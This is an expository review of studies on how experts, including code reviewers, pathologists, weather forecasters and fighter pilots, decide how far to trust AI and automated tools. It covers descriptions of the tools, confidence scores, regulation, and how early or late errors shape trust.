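Most developers decide whether to approve code without anything like a formal proof. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about the evidence they want before approving a change. More than half had developed software for over seven years, and 78% had reviewed at least ten changes written mainly by AI. They answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written by AI.

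| Stated practice | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves despite the uncertainty but records it | 19.8% | 5.5% |

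Overall, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, 27.6% about the same amount and 11.3% less. People's experience as developers or reviewers did not reliably predict how much less they trusted AI-written code.

Reviewers were less likely to treat test coverage as enough to approve a change if AI had written it. But when checking difficult logic, more of them said they would run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes (65.0%) than for human-written ones (52.1%). One in five would rewrite part of the AI-written logic themselves, about twice as many as for a colleague's code.

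Both answers make sense if the reviewer distrusts the tests as well as the code. The Firefox tests were convincing because they failed, and an engineer could see the failure for herself. An AI-written change typically comes with passing tests, which show only that the code works in the cases they cover. If the same model wrote the code and the tests, both may omit the same case. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 15.8% mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." More of them (40.5%) said the AI lacked knowledge of the project, which was also core developers' most common objection in Cynthia's study of AI review comments.

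Many respondents also missed having a person to question. For human-written code, 70.9% would ask the author to clarify difficult logic, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. Nearly 30% of those who explained their difficulty mentioned accountability or communication, for example that nobody could defend the code or maintain it later. An author often has to vouch for a claim that a change is safe, but not for a failing test.

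These answers describe what people say they do. The researchers gathered almost 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn but received 261 responses, so people with strong views about AI-written code may have been more likely to take part. Some of the matched questions also differed in wording. For human-written code, respondents could say they trusted the author's reasoning, while the matching option for AI-written code was to trust the output if the tests passed.

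Experiments give less reason to think that reviewers treat AI-written code so differently. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically reliable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

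## What should experts be told about the tool itself?

An expert who receives a failing test or a proof can ignore most facts about the tool that produced it, because the evidence is conclusive. Many verdicts come without such evidence. A pathologist who disagrees with a tool's rating of a cancer's severity can look at the tissue again, but no calculation will settle the matter. How much weight she should give the tool's verdict then depends on what she knows about the tool. Its developers can tell her what they designed it to do, which data they trained it on, how accurate it has been and where it fails. They can also show her its confidence in each verdict.

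### What pathologists and forecasters ask for

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted far more than the reasons for each prediction, including to know, before using the tool, its strengths and limitations, its point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as the standards a colleague applies and how well those fit their own.

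A network learns from labels that particular doctors supplied, so it can reflect their point of view. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that pathologists wanted to know who had labelled the training slides, whether the tool tended to grade cancers too high or too low, whether it had access to the patient's history, and which errors its designers had tried hardest to avoid. The pathologists worried much more about missed tumours than false alarms, because they would review anything the tool marked but might never look again at what it had passed over. The developers then retuned the model to miss fewer tumours.

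US weather forecasters have similar priorities. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, whose median experience was 16 years, between October 2021 and May 2022. Each examined one of two machine-learning prototypes, which predicted either large hail or the form that storms would take. In a survey beforehand, at least half rated it essential to know how a tool's past forecasts had compared with the actual weather, how that record compared with other tools', and in what circumstances the tool fails.

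During the interviews, the forecasters read about the prototype one topic at a time and said whether each topic changed how trustworthy they thought the prototype was.

| Information about the tool | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record against actual weather | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Technique used | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training (only 14 answers reported) | 11 | 2 | 1 |
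| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Almost everything the forecasters learned about the prototypes made them trust the tools more. The interviews can't show whether that extra trust was deserved, because the forecasters made no forecasts with the prototypes and saw no bad tool for comparison.

The forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to know about a tool's inner workings. One would use any model that performed well without asking what was in it. Another said, "I don't trust black boxes", and wanted both to understand a model and to see it in action. One forecaster wanted training on how the probabilities were calculated to happen before the storm season, not on the day of a severe storm. The same forecaster said experienced colleagues build a mental catalogue of which models do well in which kinds of weather. That catalogue is close to calibrated trust, and most of it comes from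 using the models.

### Turning accuracy into a decision

Most developers describe a tool's record with overall figures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real problems it finds). When Cai and colleagues gave pathologists such figures, they did not know how to use them. The pathologists were unsure how often they themselves made mistakes on each type of case, so they couldn't tell when the tool was likely to be better.

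Suppose a pathologist and a tool each sort 100 cancers into grade 1 or the more serious grade 2, and each is right about 80. They agree on 80 cancers, of which they get 70 right. That leaves 20 disputes:

| Dispute | Tool right | Pathologist right |
|---|---|---|
| She says grade 2, the tool says grade 1 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| She says grade 1, the tool says grade 2 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The overall figures give her no reason to prefer either opinion. But both she and the tool tend to grade too high, so when they disagree and one grade is 1, that grade is usually right. If she accepts the tool's grade when it is 1 and keeps her own when hers is 1, she will be right about 86 cancers instead of 80.

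The real tool's main advantage was of this sort. It was good at distinguishing the lowest grade group from the next one up, where pathologists tended to grade too high. Cai and colleagues therefore advised pathologists who were torn between the two groups to consider the tool's grade carefully if it was the lower one. Twenty pathologists received this advice, along with other information about the tool, before grading biopsies with and without its help over eight weeks.

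Of the 17 pathologists who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the advice. They graded 71% of cases correctly without the tool and 78% with it, while the other eight went from 69% to 72%. Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, and they rightly say that it cannot establish cause. Those who remembered the advice may have been more attentive, or remembered it because it had worked for them. Still, the two groups performed about equally well without the tool, so a general difference in skill is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

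Advice this specific requires data that developers may not have. Pathologists asked how well the model performed on difficult material, such as crushed tissue, but the team had labelled its slides only by cancer grade and couldn't say. The developers had to add new labels before they could measure performance on such cases.

A stated accuracy also applies only to cases like the ones the developers tested the tool on. The precision of the code reviewer in the earlier example depended heavily on how many of the changes were defective. An expert whose cases differ from the developers' should expect different accuracy, and she can compare the stated figure with the results she sees.

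She can learn only a little from a few cases. A tool that is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting three or more of its first ten verdicts wrong. Exactly three errors in ten would be between four and five times as likely from a tool that is right 70% of the time. Three errors should therefore make her doubt the stated figure, but how far she lowers her estimate should depend on how good the evidence for that figure was. If the tool got 30 of 100 verdicts wrong, she could safely conclude that the stated figure didn't apply to her cases.

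### Confidence in a single case

A confidence score estimates the chance that a single verdict is right. If the scores are accurate, about 90% of the verdicts with a score of 90% will be correct. Several forecasters valued the *reliability diagram*, a chart that checks this. It groups past forecasts by stated probability and shows how often the predicted event happened in each group. If hail fell only half the times a tool gave it a 90% chance, the forecaster knows to discount high probabilities from that tool.

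Even perfectly accurate scores may not improve an expert's decisions. Suppose a tool reads 100 scans and reports 96% confidence for half of them and 64% for the rest. Two radiologists are each right on 80 scans when working alone, as is the tool:

| Correct readings | Tool 96% confident (50 scans) | Tool 64% confident (50 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 48 | 32 |
| First radiologist | 40 | 40 |
| Second radiologist | 48 | 32 |

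Each radiologist follows the tool when its confidence is high and her own judgement when it is low. The first gets 48 + 40 = 88 scans right. The second gets 48 + 32 = 80, no better than before, because the scans that are difficult for the tool are also difficult for her. Her trust in the tool is as well calibrated as her colleague's, but she lacks the knowledge to make up for the tool's weakness on those scans. The confidence score could still help her decide which patients need another test.

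### Showing pilots what the system is about to do

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. A pilot that close to a crash has no time to consult a confidence score. Pilots can switch the system off, so it protects them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

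Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots with extensive experience of the system. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms, and also on its known reliability. The designers had aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, and the pilots had seen the system work in flight tests. They also liked that it pulled up in a way that matched their training.

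During the flight, the pilot sees two arrows on her display that move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point at which the system will take over. The test pilots said that this helped them anticipate what the system would do. But Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could also use the arrows to judge how close to the ground she can safely fly, and take risks that she would otherwise have avoided. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) raised the same concern in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, after interviewing operational F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. They found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but that the arrows could change how they flew. Accurate information about a safety system can therefore lead users to take risks that offset some of the safety it provides.

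Operational pilots also have less direct experience with the system than test pilots. In a survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% said the system had ever activated while they were flying. The rest had to rely on what they had heard and read about it, including reports of the lives it had saved.

### Reviewability as a legal test

In the United States, what a developer tells doctors about a tool can affect whether the law treats it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, exempts some decision-support software from that category, and so from the rules that devices must meet. The software must satisfy four conditions:

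1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

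The first condition rules out every tool that analyzes X-rays, mammograms or brain scans, no matter how good its explanations are. The fourth makes reviewability a legal test for the remaining tools.

According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. It issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. This version recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it arrives at recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to her patients. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing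 or unexpected data.

These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways. But the FDA does not accept that software for urgent, critical decisions can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third condition, and criticizes the FDA for still not saying when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples give some indication. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software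 predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device.

Software can meet the recommendations without making individual results easy to check. One of the FDA's examples lists treatments for kidney failure based on clinical guidelines. A doctor can open the guideline and see whether it recommends those treatments for a patient like hers. She can't check a statistical estimate of heart risk this way. She can learn how the model performed in studies and whether they included similar patients. That lets her judge how far to trust the model in general, but not whether this patient's figure is right.

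The legal test also concerns what the software allows a professional to do, but she might not do it. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians could see heat maps showing that a biased model was relying on the wrong parts of an X-ray, but most of the harm remained. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can in practice review the basis of a recommendation. Such tests would be more informative if they included some wrong recommendations.

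The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to explain their capabilities, accuracy and limitations to the organisations that use them, and to design the systems so that people can oversee and override them. The Act became law in 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages over several years.

### Calibration or reassurance

Some true statements about a tool would make almost anyone trust it more without helping them tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of one such description. In the study, 42 students, mostly novices in AI, took part in a practice job interview and later reviewed ratings of how concise and anxious their answers were. The students believed an AI model had produced the ratings, but trained researchers had.

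Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The others read that it was an advanced neural network from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles and then on more than 100 interview transcripts. The second group rated their answers closer to how the supposed model did, agreed more with its written advice and said they were more willing to apply it. Their stated trust was not reliably higher, so measuring only stated trust would not have revealed the effect.

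The researchers had rated both groups' answers in the same way, so the impressive description increased agreement even though the ratings were no better. But the participants were students judging their own interviews, and experts might be harder to impress. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in an automated system in real use, cautions that laboratory results from novices may not apply to working operators. The two descriptions also differed in several ways, including a label of "Basic" or "Advanced", so the experiment can't show which differences mattered.

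Experts respond to information about how a tool was developed. Several of the pathologists in Cai's study had more confidence in the tool because its developers had tested it against the judgements of specialists in urological cancers, and one might otherwise have been more inclined to ignore it. This is a sensible reason for more trust, since those specialists are likely to grade more accurately than general pathologists. But it doesn't help a pathologist tell which of the tool's verdicts are right, so one who knows only this will follow more wrong verdicts as well as more right ones.

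Information about where a tool might fail has a different effect. The developers of the storm prototype trained it on one weather model's output and then applied it to another's. When the nine forecasters who examined it learned this, four found it more trustworthy, two found it less so and three did not change their minds. No other topic in the interviews divided them as much. Some thought the tool had coped well with the new data, while others were wary because it had not been trained on them. Either way, they had learned of a particular situation in which to watch the tool more closely.

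Information about a tool is most likely to improve calibration when it gives an expert a reason to treat some verdicts differently from others. This includes the tool's record on each kind of case, preferably next to her own; the conditions in which it fails; and confidence scores that have matched past results. Learning that the tool has a famous developer, a sophisticated technique or a huge training set mainly reassures her, unless she can connect it to the cases in front of her. The evidence for this distinction is still thin. The studies of forecasters and pilots did not measure whether information about the tool improved their decisions. Among the pathologists, the clearest sign of a benefit was the difference between nine who remembered one piece of advice and eight who did not mention it.

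## How much does an early visible error cost?

An expert will judge a tool by its results as well as by what she has read about it, and she may make up her mind after the first few results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that visible errors put people off. In five experiments, 2,367 people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. They were online workers and visitors to a university laboratory, not trained forecasters.

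### Betting against the better forecaster

In the first experiment, 361 participants predicted former business students' percentile ranks among their classmates. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true answer after each. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw the answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

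Participants who had seen the model's predictions bet on it less often than those who had not. Three later experiments repeated the comparison with the same result. In two of them, people estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the third, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts. 83% of them saw the model outperform the human, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it.

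Participants were right to lower their opinion of the model. The next table shows how often participants in the first experiment expected each forecaster to come within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual rates are calculated from the average bonus each choice would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
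| Their own predictions | 48% | 27% |
| The model's predictions | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual rate** | 18% | 14% |

Participants greatly overestimated how well both the model and the human would forecast, and seeing the model's errors made their estimates of its performance more accurate. Those who saw both sets of predictions still correctly rated the model slightly above themselves. Their mistake was in choosing which forecaster to bet on. Across the experiments, participants who reported equal confidence in the model and the human usually bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model make predictions.

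In the largest experiment, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

People also use generative AI less when they see it make more errors, which is a sensible response to a worse tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues found this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a study of 577 people using a diagram-drawing tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Neither set of experiments shows whether an error reduces reliance more when it comes early, because testing that requires showing people the same errors in different orders.

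### The same errors in a different order

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) ran such an experiment with photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. They analysed the answers of 111 people, 55 with training in entomology (the study of insects) and 56 with little or none.

Each participant looked at 40 photographs, each with a name and highlighting prepared by an entomologist. The names were presented as the output of an image classifier, and the highlighting as the parts of the picture that had led to them. Of the 40 names, 21 were wrong, so the classifier appeared to be 47.5% accurate. About half the participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

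The order made no reliable difference to untrained participants' average trust. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way, probably because they could not recognise many of its errors. Trained participants who saw the errors first trusted it less, on average, than those who saw the right names first.

An average of eight ratings can make a first impression look more lasting than it is. Imagine an unbiased observer whose trust always equals the share of names that have been right so far:

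| Photographs seen | Right names first | Wrong names first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| **Average of all eight ratings** | 80% | 17% |

This observer ends with the same opinion in both cases, but the averages are 63 points apart. So the difference in the trained participants' average trust is weak evidence that early errors did lasting harm.

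The participants' comments at the end are better evidence. Of the 28 who saw the right names first, 21 said their trust had fallen, as the unbiased observer's would have. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only 8 said their trust had risen. Another 11 expressed strong distrust throughout, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the names had become more accurate. One participant noticed the improvement but by then found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

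Trained participants who had seen the errors first also gave lower estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy, even though everyone had seen the same 40 names by then. But the effect of order on their answers to a final questionnaire about trust narrowly missed statistical significance.

The 11 who remained distrustful were reasonable to do so, because the classifier was wrong more often than right. A run of 21 errors is very different from one early error by a good tool. The session lasted about 20 minutes. Nobody had to act on the names, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. "Experienced" meant at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and many professionals have far more training.

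The contrast between trained and untrained participants probably applies more widely, because people have to recognise an error before it can put them off. A faulty tool may therefore make a worse first impression on experts than on novices, because experts notice more of its faults.

### Effects that last and effects that fade

In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that people relied on a predictive algorithm substantially less after a serious early error, and that the effect persisted. A serious error after a long period of use had a smaller, temporary effect. When users had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference.

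An early error could do lasting damage to a user's trust, even if she weighs the evidence fairly. A tool that gets one of its first two verdicts wrong has been right 50% of the time, while a tool that makes its first error on the fiftieth verdict has been right 98% of the time. If she keeps using the tool, the early error will count for less as its record grows, but if she stops, she will never see the correct verdicts that might have changed her mind.

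Showing people a tool's faults at the start can reduce their reliance on it, even when the aim is to improve their judgement. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise that had people critically examine an AI system's performance. The 234 participants relied on the system less as a result, but not more appropriately. He and colleagues suggest this may be because the exercise exposed the system's weaknesses too early.

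Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed people for longer. Their 201 online participants completed three sessions, each two days apart. In each session, they twice had to find the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask an automated aid for a suggestion and check it against the details of the house before submitting it. The aid was either always right or always wrong within a session, and the researchers tested all eight possible sequences.

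Participants rated their trust after each of three sessions. When the aid was right in only one session, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last. This average has the same weakness as Nourani's, since trust gained in the first session can raise all three ratings. When the aid was right in two sessions, the order made no reliable difference.

Behaviour in the third session measures the effect of the earlier errors more directly. In four of the groups, the aid was right in that session. The table shows how often people in these groups submitted its suggestion, calculated from the rates Tolmeijer and colleagues report for asking for suggestions and for submitting them.

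| First session | Second session | Tasks in the third session on which people submitted the aid's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62% |
| Right | Wrong | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44% |

People who had a bad session used the aid's answers less, but it seems to have mattered little whether that session came first or second. Each group had only 24 to 26 people, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, and even the gap between the first row and the others is uncertain.

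The lasting effect in *When Algorithms Err* may be absent here because participants could check each suggestion. Someone who distrusts the aid loses little by opening a suggestion and comparing it with the requirements. If it is right, she can use it even if she still distrusts the aid.

### Why late errors sometimes look worse

Other researchers have found that late errors do more harm. In a Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people operate a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. Its errors came in the first half of the task, in the second half or throughout. The more recent the errors were, the less people trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it was. Participants who had operated real agricultural vehicles were less likely than the others to rely on its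 alarms.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested the effect of a single false alarm. They asked 364 online participants to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw a supposed AI classifier's verdicts on 14 images. The false alarm came on the first image, on the last or at a random point, and some people saw none. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image.

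On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.11 when the false alarm came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the false alarm on the last image was of a kind that people in an earlier test had considered severe, and 3.35 when it was milder.

Freel and colleagues conclude that severe late errors do the most damage, especially in the military setting. But the reliable differences they list are between a severe late error and milder errors or none, not between a severe late error and an equally severe one at the start. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of severity than for an effect of timing.

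Timing made less difference in an experiment on legal judgements. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 participants evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, and found that trust fell significantly after both early and late errors.

The results conflict partly because the researchers measured trust at different times. Freel's participants rated their trust only once, either immediately after a late error or 13 correct verdicts after an early one. The comparison therefore mixes up how early the error came with how long ago it happened. A participant who remembered only the last five images would have put the classifier's accuracy at 100% if the error came first and at 80% if it came last. Nourani's participants rated their trust throughout the session, so early errors could lower more of their ratings. A fairer test would follow people for the same number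 of verdicts after an early error as after a late one.

The researchers also measured different things. Freel's participants only rated their trust, which does not show whether anyone would have stopped using the classifier. *When Algorithms Err* measured reliance and found that the effect of a late error soon faded. A late error could therefore plausibly produce the lowest trust rating on the day and still do less lasting harm than an early one.

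The effect of an early error also depends on whether users can recognise it. Freel's images showed everyday things, so people without training could object when the classifier flagged something harmless. Most people couldn't tell if a tool had misidentified a butterfly species, and even specialists can't always tell if it has misread a scan. A radiologist may learn that a tool was wrong only when a biopsy result arrives weeks later. If the tool made that error on her first day using it, the error wouldn't affect her first impression, and she might trust the tool too much until the result arrived.

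### First reports to a new customer

An early error can do the most damage when the user has not yet decided whether to adopt the tool. In 2002 Coverity, a company founded on university research, began selling a tool that looks for defects in code without running it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, written when about 700 customers had licensed the tool, describes what its developers learned.

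Before a sale, Coverity usually sent a salesperson and an engineer to run the tool on the customer's own code, which could be millions of lines long. In the early trials, the tool ran in the morning and the engineer presented its reports that afternoon, with no time to pick out the best ones. The engineer had written neither the tool nor the customer's code, but had to explain each report to the programmers on the spot.

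According to the developers, "The initial reports matter inordinately". If the first few were false, people tended to decide the tool was useless. They suggest that three false reports might be enough, but they put a question mark after the number.

A customer who gives up this quickly may be reasoning well. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool is good, with 20% of its reports false, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with 80% false. The first three reports would all be false 0.8% of the time with a good tool and 51% of the time with a bad one. If all three are false, she should think there is an 88% chance that the tool is bad.

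That calculation assumes each report is false independently of the others. A single unusual pattern in the customer's code could instead make the tool repeat one mistake many times. Three false reports would then give her much weaker evidence about the tool, and the engineer might correct the problem that day. In a meeting, though, the programmers may see only that the tool has been wrong three times.

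Programmers also rejected correct reports. One wrongly insisted that the rules of the C programming language let a program write one position past the end of an array, and after a heated argument he would only agree to disagree. More often, people called a report false because they did not understand it. They then trusted the tool less and dismissed the next complicated report more readily. A tool can therefore make a bad first impression without making any errors if its first reports are hard to follow.

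Coverity's developers changed the product because of this. They tried to keep false reports below 20% in their established checks, because they had found that rates above 30% easily led people to ignore the tool. When they had to choose, they usually chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more bugs. For many years they left out checks for *concurrency errors*, which arise when operations running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors without much difficulty, but many users could not understand the reports, so the developers left some real defects unreported to protect the tool's reputation.

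An embarrassing mistake could also cause trouble inside the customer's company. An expensive tool needed an influential supporter there, and that supporter often had at least one enemy who could use a foolish false alarm against them. The experiments would not show this effect because participants were judging a tool only for themselves.

Coverity's account draws on many encounters with working programmers whose companies had money at stake. But it gives no figures for lost sales and does not compare trials that began well with trials that began badly. Coverity's developers also warn against drawing lessons from a single company. Programmers still cite the account. For example, mb and pm215 (2026) cited it in *Everyone insane or what?*, during a discussion on the Linux news site LWN about language models that review code.

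### Beyond the first week

Professionals may use a tool for years, but most of these experiments lasted a single session, and Tolmeijer's lasted less than a week. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) observe in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* that most research measures algorithm use at only one point in time. They had 401 people make financial predictions outside the laboratory for 18 days, which is unusually long for this field but still much shorter than a professional's use of a tool may be.

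A few studies have followed professionals for longer. In Cai's study, pathologists graded biopsies over eight weeks. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists for ten months, and Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. None of these compared people who saw errors early with people who saw them late, so they can't show how much effect an early error had.

Researchers could study the effect of early errors using records from tools already in use. If a tool gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, about 35% of new users will encounter no errors in their first ten cases, and the rest will encounter at least one. If cases are assigned at random, researchers could compare how often the two groups follow the tool's verdicts six months later. They would also need to know which of the early errors the users had noticed.

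## Why do errors outweigh successes, and does trust recover?

A single trust rating at the end of an experiment can't show how trust changed along the way, so some researchers ask people to rate a tool after every verdict. These repeated ratings show how far trust falls after each error and how quickly it recovers.

### Ratings after every verdict

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray that used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

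In Lee and Moray's study, trust rose a little while the pump worked, fell sharply at each fault and then recovered gradually. They modelled each trust rating from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had just occurred. Because each rating depended partly on the one before, a fault kept trust lower for some time after the pump was working again.

Two faults are too few to show why some errors reduce trust more than others. Yang and her co-authors exposed people to many more. They showed 150 pictures to 75 adults, whose average age was 23, then asked them which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen before. After each first answer, an automated aid recommended one of the two pictures, and participants could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90%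 of the time, depending on the participant.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice when the participant's own answers were the same. When the advice was wrong, participants who had started out right lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the aid's answer, but only 3.7 if they kept their own. When the advice was right and participants had started out wrong, whether they ended up with the right answer made no reliable difference to their trust.

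Yang and colleagues call the first of these effects outcome bias, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. But an error that misleads people harms them more than one they catch, so it may be reasonable for it to reduce their trust more. Participants also chose whether to follow the advice, so the wrong advice they followed may have differed in other ways from the wrong advice they rejected, such as how sure they had been of their first answer.

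In a picture-memory task, correct advice raised participants' trust more when it corrected a mistake (+1.9) than when it agreed with an answer that was already right (+1.2). This could make it harder for a tool to gain an expert's trust, because experts are usually right before they see the advice. An expert who reacted as these participants did and caught all of the tool's errors would need about three correct recommendations to make up for each wrong one. Someone who always started out wrong and followed the tool would need about two. However, experts may take more notice than these participants did when a tool agrees with them on a difficult case.

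Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, found a similar imbalance among 21 people, mostly university students, who inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory. Each person inspected 30 glasses with each of four automatic monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%. Wrong recommendations changed trust more than right ones, and each recommendation changed it less as people got to know the monitor. Average trust in the imperfect monitors levelled off after 20 to 26 glasses, and it settled higher for the more accurate ones.

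### How much of the imbalance is bias?

An error should usually lower trust more than a success raises it. Suppose a tool has been right in 8 of 10 cases, and a user's trust equals the share of its verdicts that have been right. If the next verdict is right, her trust rises from 80% to 82%. If it is wrong, her trust falls to 73%. She counts both verdicts equally, but the error moves her trust four times as far because she already expected the tool to be right.

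The imbalance should be larger for better tools. For an unbiased observer who already knows a tool's record, an error moves trust just over twice as far as a success if the tool is right 70% of the time, and nine times as far if it is right 90% of the time. The ratio of about three among Yang's participants, whose aids were right 80% of the time on average, is therefore not evidence that they overreacted.

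Trust that stayed below a tool's accuracy would be better evidence that errors outweigh successes. After 40 trials, participants' average trust was 57 for the 70% accurate aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. All three ratings are lower than the aid's accuracy, but the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so a rating of 57 does not necessarily mean that a participant expected the aid to be right 57% of the time.

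Many researchers have suspected that people judge machines more strictly than they judge other people. The *perfect automation schema* is the expectation that machines do not err. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes it as combining high initial expectations with low forgiveness after a failure. In this view, people know that humans make mistakes, so a colleague's error does not surprise them much, whereas a machine's error suggests that the machine is broken.

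*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking, the tendency to see automation as either working perfectly or not working at all. In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, used imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. The two scores were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not.

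In an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, described in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues did not find that people started out trusting a machine more than a person or then forgave it less. Both patterns would be expected if most people held machines to a stricter standard. Participants received support that they believed came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

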